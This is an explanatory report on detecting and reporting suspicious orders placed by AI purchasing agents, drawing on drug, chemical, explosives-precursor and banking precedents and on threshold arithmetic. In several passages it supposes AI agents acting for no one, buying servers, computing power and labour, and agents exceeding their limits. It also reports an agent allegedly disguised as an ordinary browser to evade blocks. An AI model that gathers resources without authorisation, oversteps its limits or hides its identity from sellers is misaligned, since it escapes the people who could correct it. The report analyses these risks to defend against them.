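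The best-known court case depended on what a company did after its software flagged orders. Masters Pharmaceutical supplied medicines in bulk to pharmacies across the United States. After a 2008 settlement with DEA, it agreed to install a computer program that held any order meeting the three criteria. According to Midpage's case summary, *Masters Pharmaceutical, Inc. v. Drug Enforcement Administration* (2017), staff were then supposed to investigate using the pharmacy's dispensing records, telephone calls and site visits, and document the result. If they still had doubts, they were supposed to report the order or decline to ship it.

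On paper, this closely resembles the procedure for the pool company. The DEA alleged that Masters failed to report or properly investigate hundreds of suspicious orders for oxycodone, a strong opioid. It also accused employees of editing or deleting held orders, or shipping them after cursory or undocumented inquiries. According to Pharmaceutical Commerce's *DEA's manufacturer and distributor data-collection requirements are changing*, the case concerned sales between 2009 and 2011 to eight pharmacies that Masters knew, or should have known, were diverting the drug.

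An administrative law judge found that Masters had substantially complied with its duties. The head of the DEA disagreed and revoked the registration the company needed to sell controlled drugs. In June 2017 a federal appeals court upheld the revocation. According to Justia's summary of *Masters Pharmaceutical, Inc. v. DEA* (2017), the court accepted that any order the program held was presumed suspicious, and that employees had rarely investigated enough to dispel the suspicion.

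A company that installs a system to flag suspicious orders needs enough staff to investigate every order the system stops. Because the company also chooses the thresholds, it has an incentive to set them so loosely that the system rarely flags anything. A rule for AI-originated orders could create the same incentive if it punished sellers only for ignoring flags and not for having a system that raised none.

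McKesson, a much larger distributor, disagreed with DEA about when a report was due. The law firm Frier Levitt's *The Drug Enforcement Administration's Proposed Two-Option Format for Suspicious Order Reporting* recounts that a 2008 settlement let McKesson ship a potentially suspicious order without reporting it if a detailed review found a legitimate purpose. Years later, DEA penalised the company for failing to report unusual orders. Frier Levitt cites the case in criticising a 2020 DEA proposal that would again have let distributors investigate before reporting.

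For AI-originated orders, investigating first still seems right, because one phone call can clear up a misread stock figure. But the rule has to state how long the seller may take and what counts as a satisfactory answer. The seller's software should also prevent employees from deleting a hold or lowering the quantity so that the order no longer triggers the alarm.

### Chemicals and explosives precursors

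US sellers of "listed chemicals", which have lawful uses but can also be used to make illegal drugs, have a broader duty. DEA's 2023 letter to the industry, *Reporting Regulated Transactions Involving Listed Chemicals*, lists as grounds for a report an extraordinary quantity, an uncommon method of payment or delivery, and any other circumstance that the seller believes may indicate illegal use. The seller must tell DEA orally at the earliest practicable opportunity and file a written report within 15 calendar days.

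This two-stage arrangement would suit AI-originated orders. A seller may learn within an hour that the supposed customer never authorised the order, but need another week to work out whose agent placed it. The early call could let officials act before the goods leave the warehouse.

According to vLex's *21 U.S.C. § 830*, the seller must also identify the other party, who must present proof of identity. The Code of Federal Regulations' *21 CFR § 1310.04* (2010) requires a seller with several places of business to devise a system for detecting anyone who splits purchases among them to stay below a threshold. The rule covers only the seller's own branches, so it would not reveal purchases from a competitor.

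An EU regulation requires sellers and online marketplaces to report suspicious transactions in explosives precursors within 24 hours. It lists five kinds of behaviour to look for: a customer may be unclear about the intended use, be unfamiliar with it or unable to explain it plausibly, want unusual quantities, combinations or concentrations, refuse to prove their identity or status, or insist on an unusual method of payment. The 24 hours begin when the seller considers the transaction suspicious, which leaves time to telephone the customer first. However, the deadline never begins if the seller doesn't decide whether the transaction is suspicious.

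Each EU country has at least one contact point for these reports, and contact points must be available day and night. The European Commission's *Legislation on chemicals used in Home Made Explosives* (2025) lists sixteen for Germany, one in each state's police. A report goes to the country where the customer made or attempted the purchase. If an AI agent tried to buy from sellers in Belgium, France and the Netherlands on the same afternoon, three offices would each receive one report.

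The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2018) provides the most thorough evidence on whether the reports work. It evaluated an earlier version of the law that had applied since September 2014. The number of reports had risen. In 2015 a shop's report of a suspicious purchase helped German police stop a planned attack on a cycle race in Frankfurt, and the Commission credited reports with helping to prevent attacks in several cases.

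The rest of the evaluation was less encouraging. Reporting levels varied greatly between countries, and many retailers didn't know that they sold regulated substances. Some buyers had varied the timing, method and quantity of their purchases to avoid notice. In countries that required shops to register buyers, investigators reportedly found that terrorists had often registered under their real names, but nobody had checked the registers until after the attack. Agent credentials may likewise fail to prevent harm if nobody checks them in time.

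Online sales worried 77% of respondents to the Commission's public consultation, mainly because sellers found it hard to identify buyers and notice suspicious transactions. The evaluation couldn't show what share of reports was useful, because accurate counts were rarely available. Its survey of businesses drew only 24 replies from 273 companies.

The 2019 regulation fixed some of these weaknesses by naming online marketplaces and defining who counts as a professional user. It is not yet clear whether it has worked better. The Commission held a public consultation for a new evaluation between March and June 2025 and was still working on the evaluation that November. Some countries have also been slow to put the rules into national law. In September 2026, Bulgaria's government approved a bill that designates the contact point and sets penalties for companies that don't report, according to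 Novinata.bg's *Затягат контрола върху вещества за производство на експлозиви заради заплахата от тероризъм*.

The EU is now revising its separate rules on drug precursors. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes tougher chemical rules to combat drug precursors in online trade* describes a draft that members of the European Parliament backed in committee this autumn. Companies would have to report suspicious transactions even in unlisted chemicals, and marketplaces would have to check sellers' authorisations before publishing their offers. National governments want companies from outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it who is responsible for compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *EU Council backs targeting drug precursors in sweeping crackdown*. The proposal concerns sellers, but legislators could ask the same of foreign customers whose AI agents order dangerous goods, so that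 suppliers have someone in the EU to call.

### Why banks report so much

Banks report possible money laundering to a national financial intelligence unit, which analyses the reports and passes on those that may help investigators. Countries set different thresholds for reporting. According to ACAMS's *Suspicious activity reporting varies significantly across Europe*, Dutch institutions must report any transaction that looks unusual, and the Dutch unit decides which ones are suspicious. Banks in the 12 largest European financial markets filed an average of 254 reports each in 2017, or 545 counting the Dutch reports of unusual transactions.

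The Dutch unit received almost 3.5 million reports of unusual transactions in 2024, or about 9,600 a day, up from 2.3 million in 2023, according to AML Intelligence's *Number of STRs in Netherlands surges in 2024* (2025). Only a small share of reports seems to lead to further action. In an earlier year covered by NL Times' *€9.5 billion in suspicious transactions reported in NL last year*, the unit received about 750,000 reports and counted 57,950 transactions as suspicious. That is a ratio of just under 8%, though some of those transactions may have come from reports made in previous years. Investigators may have used even fewer in a case, since a transaction that an analyst finds suspicious may never be investigated.

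NL Times attributes the high total largely to a new rule that made banks report transactions to and from high-risk countries, whether or not anyone at the bank suspected anything. A rule to report orders because an AI agent placed them would also select by category, and it would cover more and more routine orders, such as those for paper cups, as more companies use purchasing agents.

Fear of punishment probably also increases the number of reports. A bank loses little by sending a useless report but may face a heavy fine for failing to send an important one. Vedrenne, a reporter on financial crime, writes that reports in Denmark and Germany each grew by nearly 50% amid the scandal over Danske Bank, whose Estonian branch had handled more than €200 billion in suspicious funds. Some of the additional reports may have been useful, since banks had good reason to recheck their own dealings with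 the branch. But by August 2019 the German unit had a backlog of 46,000 reports, and police later raided it over allegations that it had withheld important information from investigators.

Drug distributors had the opposite incentive, because reporting an order usually meant giving up the sale. A freelance platform's incentives would fall between these two. It loses a small commission when it refuses a job, so it might under-report when enforcement is lax and report every job an agent posts after the first large fine.

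### A report on an AI-originated order

A reporting rule for AI-originated orders should therefore require more than the involvement of an AI agent. An unusual order shouldn't be enough either if the customer explains it. Four situations seem serious enough:

- The order is for something restricted or dangerous, and no identified person confirms the order and its use by the deadline.
- The supposed customer doesn't recognise the agent, which suggests a stolen credential or a false name.
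- The seller can't find any accountable party, and the order would give the agent something of lasting use, such as equipment, computing power or an account in a person's name.
- Several orders from one agent point to harm when read together, such as errands that all concern the same individual.

If the pool company recognises the agent as its own, admits that the agent overstepped its limits and takes responsibility, a report would add little because the company can correct the agent.

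The contents of a report could follow existing practice. US chemical sellers must describe the circumstances that led to the report, such as why a payment method was uncommon. EU sellers must pass on all the details that made them suspicious, and the customer's identity "if possible". That wording allows a seller to report an AI-originated order even if it never finds out who the customer was.

| Part of the report | What the seller would include |
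|---|---|
| Account | Permanent identifier, opening date, and how the seller verified the holder |
| Channel | API, MCP, email or web page, with times |
| Credential | Issuer, public key, limits and revocation status, or "none shown" |
| Order | Goods or task, quantity, stated use, and place of delivery |
| Payment trail | Payer's name, and the card reference or wallet address |
| Model provider | Name, if a signed request reveals it; otherwise "unknown" |
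| Inquiry | Whom the seller tried to reach, by what route, and the reply |
| Reason | The circumstance that prompted the report |

The seller should mark which entries in the report it has verified and which came only from the agent. An investigator who trusts a false model name could lose days writing to the wrong firm. The report should also leave out material unrelated to the suspicion, such as the customer's orders for cleaning cloths.

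Sellers should report suspicious orders for restricted goods to the authority that already handles those goods. Staff at a contact point for chemical precursors know what quantities are unusual for a pool company, while staff at a new AI office probably wouldn't. If a person may be in danger, such as when an errand involves tracking somebody's movements, the seller should call the police. It is harder to decide where to report an order for ordinary goods with no accountable party behind it, because no existing authority obviously covers such orders.

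For these, the company that provides the AI model may be the most useful recipient. If the agent runs on its servers, the company can find the account behind the agent, check the agent's instructions and other orders, and stop it within minutes. It would have to guard against false reports, since a trader could report a competitor's agent to get it switched off. Pausing the one purchase and contacting the account holder would be a fair first step. Reporting to the company wouldn't work for an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computer, because the company that made the model can't stop it.

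Unlike an AI company, an authority can compare reports from different sellers, ask a bank who owns a card or account, ask an issuer to revoke a credential, warn other suppliers, and open a criminal investigation. It would connect reports by looking for a shared public key, payment reference or delivery address.

Existing reporting channels cover some suspicious orders placed by AI systems. The EU's contact points accept reports of suspicious orders for explosives precursors, whether a person or software placed them. Only registered distributors that sell to other registered businesses may use DEA's database, so a freelance platform could not report a suspicious job there. It is unclear whether any authority or AI company has a channel specifically for orders placed by AI systems. If none does, a platform that receives an ordinary job that no one takes responsibility for can refuse it, keep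 the record, and try the AI company's general abuse contact.

### Would anyone read the reports?

The main argument for reporting is that it can help the recipient connect orders that look harmless one at a time. If three sellers report orders involving the same key, the recipient may see a pattern that none of them could see alone.

However, a seller reports only orders it already finds odd. If each of a stalker's errands looks innocent, no platform will report any of them, and there will be no reports to connect. Finding those orders would require shared order data.

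Reports are more promising against an agent with no accountable party, because each seller can notice on its own that no one takes responsibility for the order. If five suppliers in a month report that an order for server equipment came from the same key or wallet and that they found no person behind it, the pattern is visible even though buying server equipment is legal.

It is less clear what the authority could do about the pattern. A report on explosives precursors concerns a specific crime, because the EU regulation defines suspicion in terms of the illicit manufacture of explosives. Buying servers is not a crime, and according to Krook's analysis, a user whose agent exceeds a lawful instruction isn't criminally liable. A police officer who receives such a report has no offence to investigate and perhaps no suspect, and will reasonably give priority to cases that have both. The German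 backlog built up even though money laundering is a well-defined crime with a dedicated office.

Legislators could deal with this by making it an offence to run an unidentified agent that buys certain goods, as the proposals for compulsory registration would allow. They could also give the job to a body that can act without an offence, such as a regulator that can have credentials revoked and warn sellers. Without one of these changes, a legal duty to report ordinary orders would mostly produce paperwork, and sellers would soon fill in the form without thinking.

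It would be sensible to start with restricted goods, where the offence and the recipient already exist. The current forms would need two more fields, one for the agent's credential and one for the model provider. Reports on other orders could begin as a voluntary trial among a few platforms and AI companies. The recipient should acknowledge each report, tell the seller whether it was useful, and publish how many it received and how many it acted on. Counting from the first day would be much easier than starting later. The Commission's evaluators lacked reliable counts four years after the first precursor rules took effect.

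## Setting the alarm threshold and counting false positives

A seller's alarm threshold is how odd an order must look before the software flags it for the seller to hold and question. A lower threshold catches more harmful orders but also stops more legitimate ones. Because harmful orders are so rare, whether a test is worth running usually depends on its false positives, the legitimate orders it flags.

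### Ten harmful orders in a million

Suppose, with invented figures, that a marketplace handles a million orders a year and ten of them are harmful. The base rate, the share of all orders that are harmful, is one in 100,000. The marketplace buys a test that catches 90% of harmful orders and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate ones.

The test catches nine harmful orders. It also flags 1% of the 999,990 harmless orders, or about 10,000, so only about one flagged order in 1,100 is harmful. If each review costs $20, the marketplace spends about $200,000, or $22,000 for each harmful order it catches.

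That would be a low price for stopping a poisoning but far too much for stopping a purchase of fake followers. The estimate also holds only if reviewers stay alert. After several hundred harmless orders in a row, some will start releasing orders without reading them. If reviewers miss a third of the harmful orders the test flags, each one caught costs $33,000.

The same test would work well against card fraud because fraud is far more common. Merchants surveyed for Visa's *2026 Global eCommerce Payments & Fraud Report* (2026) reported that an average of 3.5% of orders were fraudulent. In a million orders, the test would catch 31,500 fraudulent ones and wrongly flag 9,650, so more than three-quarters of its flags would be correct. A seller used to fraud software will probably expect too much from a detector for something 3,500 times rarer.

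### Choosing a threshold

Screening software often gives each order a score, and the seller chooses the score at which to hold an order. The table continues the invented example with three possible thresholds.

| Setting | Harmful orders caught | Honest orders flagged | Cost of reviews | Cost of each additional catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 6 | 500 | $10,000 | $1,700 |
| Middle | 9 | 10,000 | $200,000 | $63,000 |
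| Loose | 10 | 50,000 | $1,000,000 | $800,000 |

The last column is the one to use when choosing a threshold. If catching a harmful order prevents $50,000 of harm, the strict setting is better than the middle one, even though the middle setting's catches cost only $22,000 each on average. Moving from strict to middle costs $190,000 more and prevents only $150,000 of harm. If each catch prevented $5 million of harm, even the loose setting would be worth its cost. One seller may therefore need different thresholds for different goods.

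This sum leaves out the cost to honest customers. If each false alarm costs a customer $10 in delay, the middle setting costs customers $95,000 more in total than the strict one, though none of this appears in the seller's accounts.

People can also work around a threshold once they know it. Mehta and Deshkumar point out that a poster could avoid their rule on many places at a low price by splitting a large job into smaller ones. Checking a small random sample of the orders below the threshold would make splitting less reliable but cause a few more false alarms.

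### What machine origin is worth as evidence

A likelihood ratio shows how much a signal should change a seller's suspicion that an order is harmful. It is the share of harmful orders with the signal divided by the share of legitimate orders with it. If AI agents place 80% of harmful orders, how much an agent's involvement should change suspicion depends entirely on the share of legitimate orders that agents place.

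| Legitimate orders that agents place | Likelihood ratio | Harmful orders among agent orders |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 40 | 1 in 2,500 |
| 40% | 2 | 1 in 50,000 |
| 80% | 1 | 1 in 100,000 |

In the last row, machine origin is worthless as a signal because an agent's order is exactly as likely to be harmful as any other, even though agents still place most of the harmful orders. If honest customers used agents even more, for 90% of their orders, machine origin would be slight evidence that an order was harmless.

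Ordinary shopping is still well above the top row. NDTV Profit's *Black Friday's AI Paradox?* reports an estimate by the consultancy Bain that agents account for 0.4% of transactions worldwide. If they placed 80% of harmful orders, the likelihood ratio would now be 200. The 80% is only an assumption, and the result depends on it as much as on Bain's figure. If agents also placed 0.4% of harmful orders, their involvement would already be no evidence that an order is harmful. To measure agents' share of harmful orders, a seller would need a good number of confirmed cases and a record of who placed each order.

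A ratio can also go out of date within a season. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), a page of live data from a company that sells fraud prevention, counted 197 times as many agent orders in the week of Black Friday as in the 2025 peak season. In early September, only 15% of agent orders on Forter's network went through a shop's ordinary web pages. By late November 80% did, largely because Meta had launched its shopping agent, Muse. Combined with the growth in orders, this suggests that agent purchases through ordinary pages rose roughly 80-fold in under three months. A shop that treated automated browsing as a sign of fraud in September had some reason to, but by Black Friday the same rule would have stopped a very different group of customers.

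Sellers can multiply the likelihood ratios of several signals only if the signals are independent within harmful orders and within legitimate ones. For example, a scheduled purchasing program may normally send orders through an API, at three in the morning and seconds apart. A seller who multiplied the ratios for these three suspicious signs would count much the same fact three times.

### What a missing credential is worth

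A missing delegation credential, by contrast, becomes more informative as more honest agents carry credentials. Suppose that, among orders the seller knows came from agents, 95% of the harmful ones carry no credential. If 95% of honest agents also carry none, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the seller learns nothing from a missing credential. The ratio rises to 1.9 when half of honest agents have credentials, and to 19 when 95% do.

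Criminals will adapt, however. If nearly all honest agents carry credentials, it becomes worth stealing one or paying someone to register. Suppose this reduces the share of harmful orders without a credential from 95% to 40%. The ratio for a missing credential drops from 19 to 8, which is still useful. A valid credential loses much more of its value as evidence, because it now makes an order only about 1.6 times less likely to be harmful, down from about 19 times. Sellers of dangerous goods therefore still need to check customers who have credentials, even when adoption is widespread.

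### One error in 252 postings

By Mehta and Deshkumar's count, their seven screening rules wrongly flagged one of 252 legitimate postings, or 0.4%, and about 98% of the flags were right. The 98% also depends on the base rate, and by the same count one posting in six on the site was abusive.

Suppose a larger marketplace has one abusive posting in 1,000, and the rules catch every one. Among 100,000 postings, the rules flag the 100 abusive ones and 0.4% of the other 99,900, which is about 400. Only 20% of the flags are now correct, although the rules are no worse. The share of flags that are correct is called the precision of the test.

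A single error is also very weak evidence about the error rate. A 95% confidence interval for one error in 252 runs from 0.01% to 2.2%. Precision on the larger marketplace would be 91% at the lower end of that range and 4% at the upper end. This assumes the study's count of one error is correct. The study's own class totals imply that at least 17 of the flags were false alarms, which would put precision under 2%.

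A platform can get a much better estimate without stopping any orders by running the rules on 10,000 past postings and having employees read the flagged ones. If 50 were flagged and 40 of those were legitimate, the interval for the false positive rate would shrink to about 0.3% to 0.5%. With one abusive posting in 1,000, precision would be between 16% and 26%. Fifty reviews at $20 each would cost $1,000, which is little compared with the cost of a bad rule.

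Harmful orders that a test misses are much harder to count. With the middle setting in the first example, one harmful order remains among the roughly 990,000 that the test passed. An employee who read 10,000 of those at random would have a 1% chance of finding it. Sellers will mostly learn about missed orders from the police, injured people or other sellers.

### What reviews cost in practice

Many online shops already accept a higher false positive rate than the 1% in these examples. In Visa's survey of 1,278 merchants, 65% estimated that they wrongly treated between 2% and 10% of orders as fraudulent, with most of these estimates nearer the lower end. The true figure is uncertain because a shop rarely finds out that a customer it turned away was honest.

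The merchants checked an average of 21% of orders by hand and declined 18% of those. Most of the checked orders therefore went ahead, but the shop still paid for the review and the customer still had to wait.

Visa puts the average cost of resolving a dispute over "first-party misuse", in which a real customer abuses the refund system, for instance by denying a purchase, at $82. It gives no figure for a review. A dispute normally takes more work than a first look at an order, so $82 is probably too high for ordinary reviews, but it may be closer to the cost of telephoning a company, finding the right person and recording the answer. At $82 a review, each catch in the first example would cost about $91,000 instead of $22,000.

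Few merchants plan to spend much more on such work. The share naming lower operating costs as their top priority in fraud management rose from 10% in 2024 to 29% this year, and 52% expected spending on staff to stay flat or fall. A threshold that produces 10,000 reviews is unrealistic for a shop with time for 2,000, because the other 8,000 customers would have to wait or staff would approve them without review.

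### Customers whom the alarms stop

Signifyd's *What is Agentic Commerce Fraud?*, from another company that sells fraud prevention, describes how this happens to a loyal customer. Someone who has bought household goods from one shop for years, usually after browsing for a few minutes, asks an AI assistant to do the shopping. The assistant goes straight to the product and pays at the first attempt, from an internet address in a data centre far from the customer's home. The order is legitimate, but it looks so different from the customer's earlier ones that the shop's software sends it for manual review.

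Some shops refuse agents altogether. According to NDTV Profit, Amazon blocked Muse in September, and eBay, United Airlines and Kohl's restrict or block some agent activity. Gap and Coach let agents browse but not buy. Target has blocked some shopping agents by accident, and those blocks are false positives. Walmart and Sephora admit selected agents.

Refusing an agent's order can cost more than checking it. Forter puts the average agent order this season at $218, compared with $98 for a direct purchase. A shop with a 10% profit margin loses about $22 by refusing an order of that size, slightly more than the $20 cost of a review in the examples. Some customers will return and buy the item themselves, but others will send their agent to a competitor. A Signifyd executive argues in TechRadar's *When AI agents start shopping for us* that rejecting legitimate orders is a greater risk to retailers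 than fraud. Signifyd and Forter both profit when shops worry about this, but the arithmetic suggests they are right about harmless goods.

Blocking an agent is more than an inconvenience for a customer who can't easily use a web page. Digiday's *The case for and against brands blocking AI agents* briefly notes that agents offer people with disabilities another way to search and shop, but gives no figures. A person who can't operate a mouse may have no practical way to order for themselves, and a CAPTCHA may bring back the obstacle that the agent removed. A shop that blocks agents should at least offer such customers a way to register theirs.

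False positives are also likely to hurt small companies more than large ones. A large manufacturer's agent may have a certificate, a long account history and someone in purchasing to answer the phone. A two-person firm's agent may have none of these, and the person who could explain the order may be out on a job.

On a freelance platform, a false alarm also takes work away from somebody. The median posting in Mehta and Deshkumar's data had 29 applications, so removing a legitimate one wastes the time of about 29 people and costs at least one of them a fee. But a threshold that lets more postings through doesn't necessarily help workers. Of the 37 postings marked as completed, 35 had no record of a worker filling a place. To apply for one job, a researcher followed an Instagram page as required and sent a screenshot, but nobody accepted the application or paid. Some of those 35 requesters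 may have closed jobs they no longer needed, but others may have taken the work without paying.

### The "Buy for Me" orders

Merchants have tried to cope with unexpected agent orders from Amazon's "Buy for Me" feature. Customers choose a product in Amazon's app, and an AI system buys it from another shop's website. According to GeekWire, Amazon said in November 2025 that the feature covered more than 500,000 products, up from 65,000.

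Many of the shops in Amazon's Buy For Me feature hadn't agreed to take part. Modern Retail's *Brands are upset that ‘Buy For Me’ is featuring their products* (2026) describes how Angie Chua, who runs the stationery brand Bobo Design Studio, found out from a series of odd orders in late December. Several were for products that were out of stock or discontinued, so she had to cancel and refund them. The children's clothing shop Mochi Kids had to reassure a supplier whose goods had appeared on Amazon, which the supplier doesn't allow. The artist Sammy Gorin used the feature to buy one of her own products at the wholesale price, although her wholesale pages are password-protected. Wholesale orders are exempt from sales tax, so similar purchases by ordinary shoppers could have left her with a tax problem. A survey by Chua received 145 responses from brands that believed Amazon had listed their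 products without consent.

Amazon told Modern Retail that it had received positive feedback and that businesses could opt out by email. Some merchants liked the extra sales at first. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon AI Tool Offers Merchants’ Products Without Their Consent* (2026) quotes Sarah Burzio, a stationer who wasn't worried by the strange addresses because the orders brought in customers. Then people began complaining that Amazon's listings didn't always match the products.

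Mochi Kids received about 16 such orders, filled some, and then began to cancel them all. The shop had good reasons and was free to choose its customers, but real parents had ordered the clothes, and for them each cancellation was a false positive. Every order came from the same kind of address, so a blanket rule was the only one the shop could apply quickly.

More specific checks would have prevented much of the trouble. A shop's checkout should refuse an order for a discontinued sticker whoever places it, and it should ask for a resale certificate before applying a wholesale price. These checks don't require the shop to recognise an agent, and they produce hardly any false alarms. They wouldn't have helped the supplier that objected to Amazon itself, which needed to know who was behind the order. In *@buyforme.amazon, Who Dis?*, thecxevolutionist complains that merchants had an email address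 but no way to verify what the agent was authorised to buy or who would be liable for its mistakes.

### Honest agents that hide

Amazon has been on the other side of the same dispute. In November 2025, it told the AI company Perplexity to stop its Comet browser from shopping on Amazon's site. According to Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*, Amazon alleges that Perplexity agreed to pause agent shopping in 2024, then resumed it with the agent disguised as an ordinary Chrome browser.

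Amazon sued that November, and a federal judge temporarily banned the agent from the site in March 2026. An appeals court lifted the ban in August. According to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*, the court considered that Perplexity's users, not the company, "accessed" Amazon under the anti-hacking law. The court left its ruling in place in September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026), but the lawsuit can continue.

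False positives can make later tests less accurate. A shop that refuses every agent that identifies itself gives developers a reason to hide their agents. The shop then loses self-identification, its easiest and most reliable signal, and has to use its remaining tests to separate disguised honest agents from disguised harmful ones.

### Three policies on the same orders

A seller could flag every order from an agent, only agents' orders with no accountable party, or every order for dangerous goods, whoever places it. To compare these policies, we use another million invented orders, ten of them harmful. Agents place 40% of the legitimate orders. The seller can find no accountable party for 5% of those agparties' orders, and 0.2% of all legitimate orders are for dangerous goods. The comparison overstates how well all three policies would work, because it assumes that the software recognises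 every agent and that reviewers spot every harmful order they open.

| Harmful orders | Flag every agent | Flag agents with no accountable party | Flag dangerous content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 from people using false names, for dangerous chemicals | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| 2 from identified customers' agents, for dangerous chemicals | Caught | Missed | Caught |
| 2 from agents with nobody behind them, for dangerous chemicals | Caught | Caught | Caught |
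| 3 from agents with nobody behind them, for server equipment | Caught | Caught | Missed |
| 1 from a stalker's agent with a verified account, for a photograph | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| **Harmful orders caught** | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| **Honest orders flagged** | 400,000 | 20,000 | 2,000 |
| **Review cost per catch** | $1,000,000 | $80,000 | $6,700 |

Flagging every agent catches the most misuse. Its main advantage is that reviewers can spot a new kind of misuse before anyone has written a rule for it. It is also affordable while agents are rare. If agents placed only 0.4% of legitimate orders, as in Bain's estimate, the policy would flag 4,000 legitimate orders and each catch would cost about $10,000.

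Agents also make enough mistakes to justify some caution. NDTV Profit describes a Visa test of 22 AI models in which shopping agents failed in about 43% of runs, and more than half of those failures involved buying something that didn't meet the customer's requirements. But a wrong purchase, such as the wrong pair of shoes, can be handled as a return. The case for flagging every agent order weakens as more honest customers use agents, and a reviewer who opened the stalker's request for a photograph would probably release it anyway.

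The case for flagging agents with no accountable party is strongest if the main fear is an AI system acting for no one. Such a system might buy servers, rent storage and hire a technician. A rule that checks only what is being ordered would pass all of these ordinary purchases. They are worrying because no person has authorised them, so it matters that a machine placed the orders, whereas an order for a poison is worrying whether or not a machine placed it.

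Machine origin alone is a weak signal of this threat when agents also place many legitimate orders. Agents place all the threat's orders by definition, so the likelihood ratio is 50 if they place 2% of legitimate orders, 2.5 if they place 40% and 1.25 if they place 80%. A seller can use machine origin to decide which orders to ask about, but a buyer's failure to say who is responsible is stronger evidence.

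Sellers can fairly ask more of software than of an anonymous human buyer when the order is for something like a rack of servers, because the human can notice a mistake, get tired, or go to prison. Asking more of software would be unfair for a purchase as small as a packet of screws, since shops sell to anonymous people every day.

Sellers can adopt this policy before most agents have credentials. An agent without one may be using the account of a customer the seller has known for years. Digiday reports that Target's terms now treat an agent's purchases as authorised by the shopper. With such a clause and a verified account, the seller has an accountable party even if the agent can't prove anything about itself. If the seller instead flagged every order that lacked a credential, it would flag almost every agent today.

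Flagging dangerous content costs the least per catch and is the only policy that stops people as well as agents. It doesn't depend on detecting software, so posing as a person doesn't help an agent evade it, and honest agents have no reason to do so. Its precision also stays the same however many customers use agents. But someone has to define the danger, which isn't possible for most errands.

### Tiers by hazard

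Together, the last two policies catch nine of the ten harmful orders, missing only the stalker's. But they also flag about 22,000 honest orders, at a cost of about $49,000 per harmful order caught, because the check for an accountable party still applies to agents buying cups.

A seller can avoid most of that cost by matching the check to the hazard.

| Tier | Examples | What the seller requires |
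|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Paper cups, shelf brackets, holding a sign | Payment, a stock check, and limits on speed and spending |
| Useful to an uncontrolled agent, or aimed at a person | Servers, online accounts, hiring 100 workers, photographs of a home | An accountable party, and a hold if there is none |
| Dangerous or restricted | Explosives precursors, virus genes, export-controlled parts | Identity and intended use from every customer, and a named person's confirmation if an agent orders |

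Suppose a tenth of agent orders fall into the middle tier. The check for an accountable party then flags 2,000 honest orders instead of 20,000. The dangerous tier adds another 2,000, for a total of about 4,000. The seller still catches nine harmful orders, at a cost of about $8,900 each. Nearly all the saving comes from not checking harmless purchases.

The stalker's errand still goes undetected, because the account is genuine and the photograph looks innocent. Detecting it would require linking it to the stalker's other errands, but that is a narrower search than reviewing every agent.

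In the ordinary tier, limits remove much of the need for an alarm. Walmart lets customers cap an agent's spending at $50, $100 or $200, according to Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026). Such a cap limits how much a faulty agent can spend without sending any order to a reviewer. Mehta and Deshkumar recommend limiting how fast each key can post jobs, and requiring a person's approval for jobs that exceed a set price or number of places, or that involve certain types of task.

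The boundaries between tiers will also cause errors. A school that buys ten laptops through an agent looks a little like an agent gathering computing power, and a new firm with no account history will be put in the wrong tier more often than an old one. The seller can keep these errors tolerable by asking for one fact, such as a verified account holder, before it holds the order, and by recording the answer for next time. It should also repeat the test on past orders every few months. The figure of 5% for honest agents with no accountable party is invented. A seller that finds the true share is 30% should make it easier for customers to verify their accounts before it hires more reviewers.
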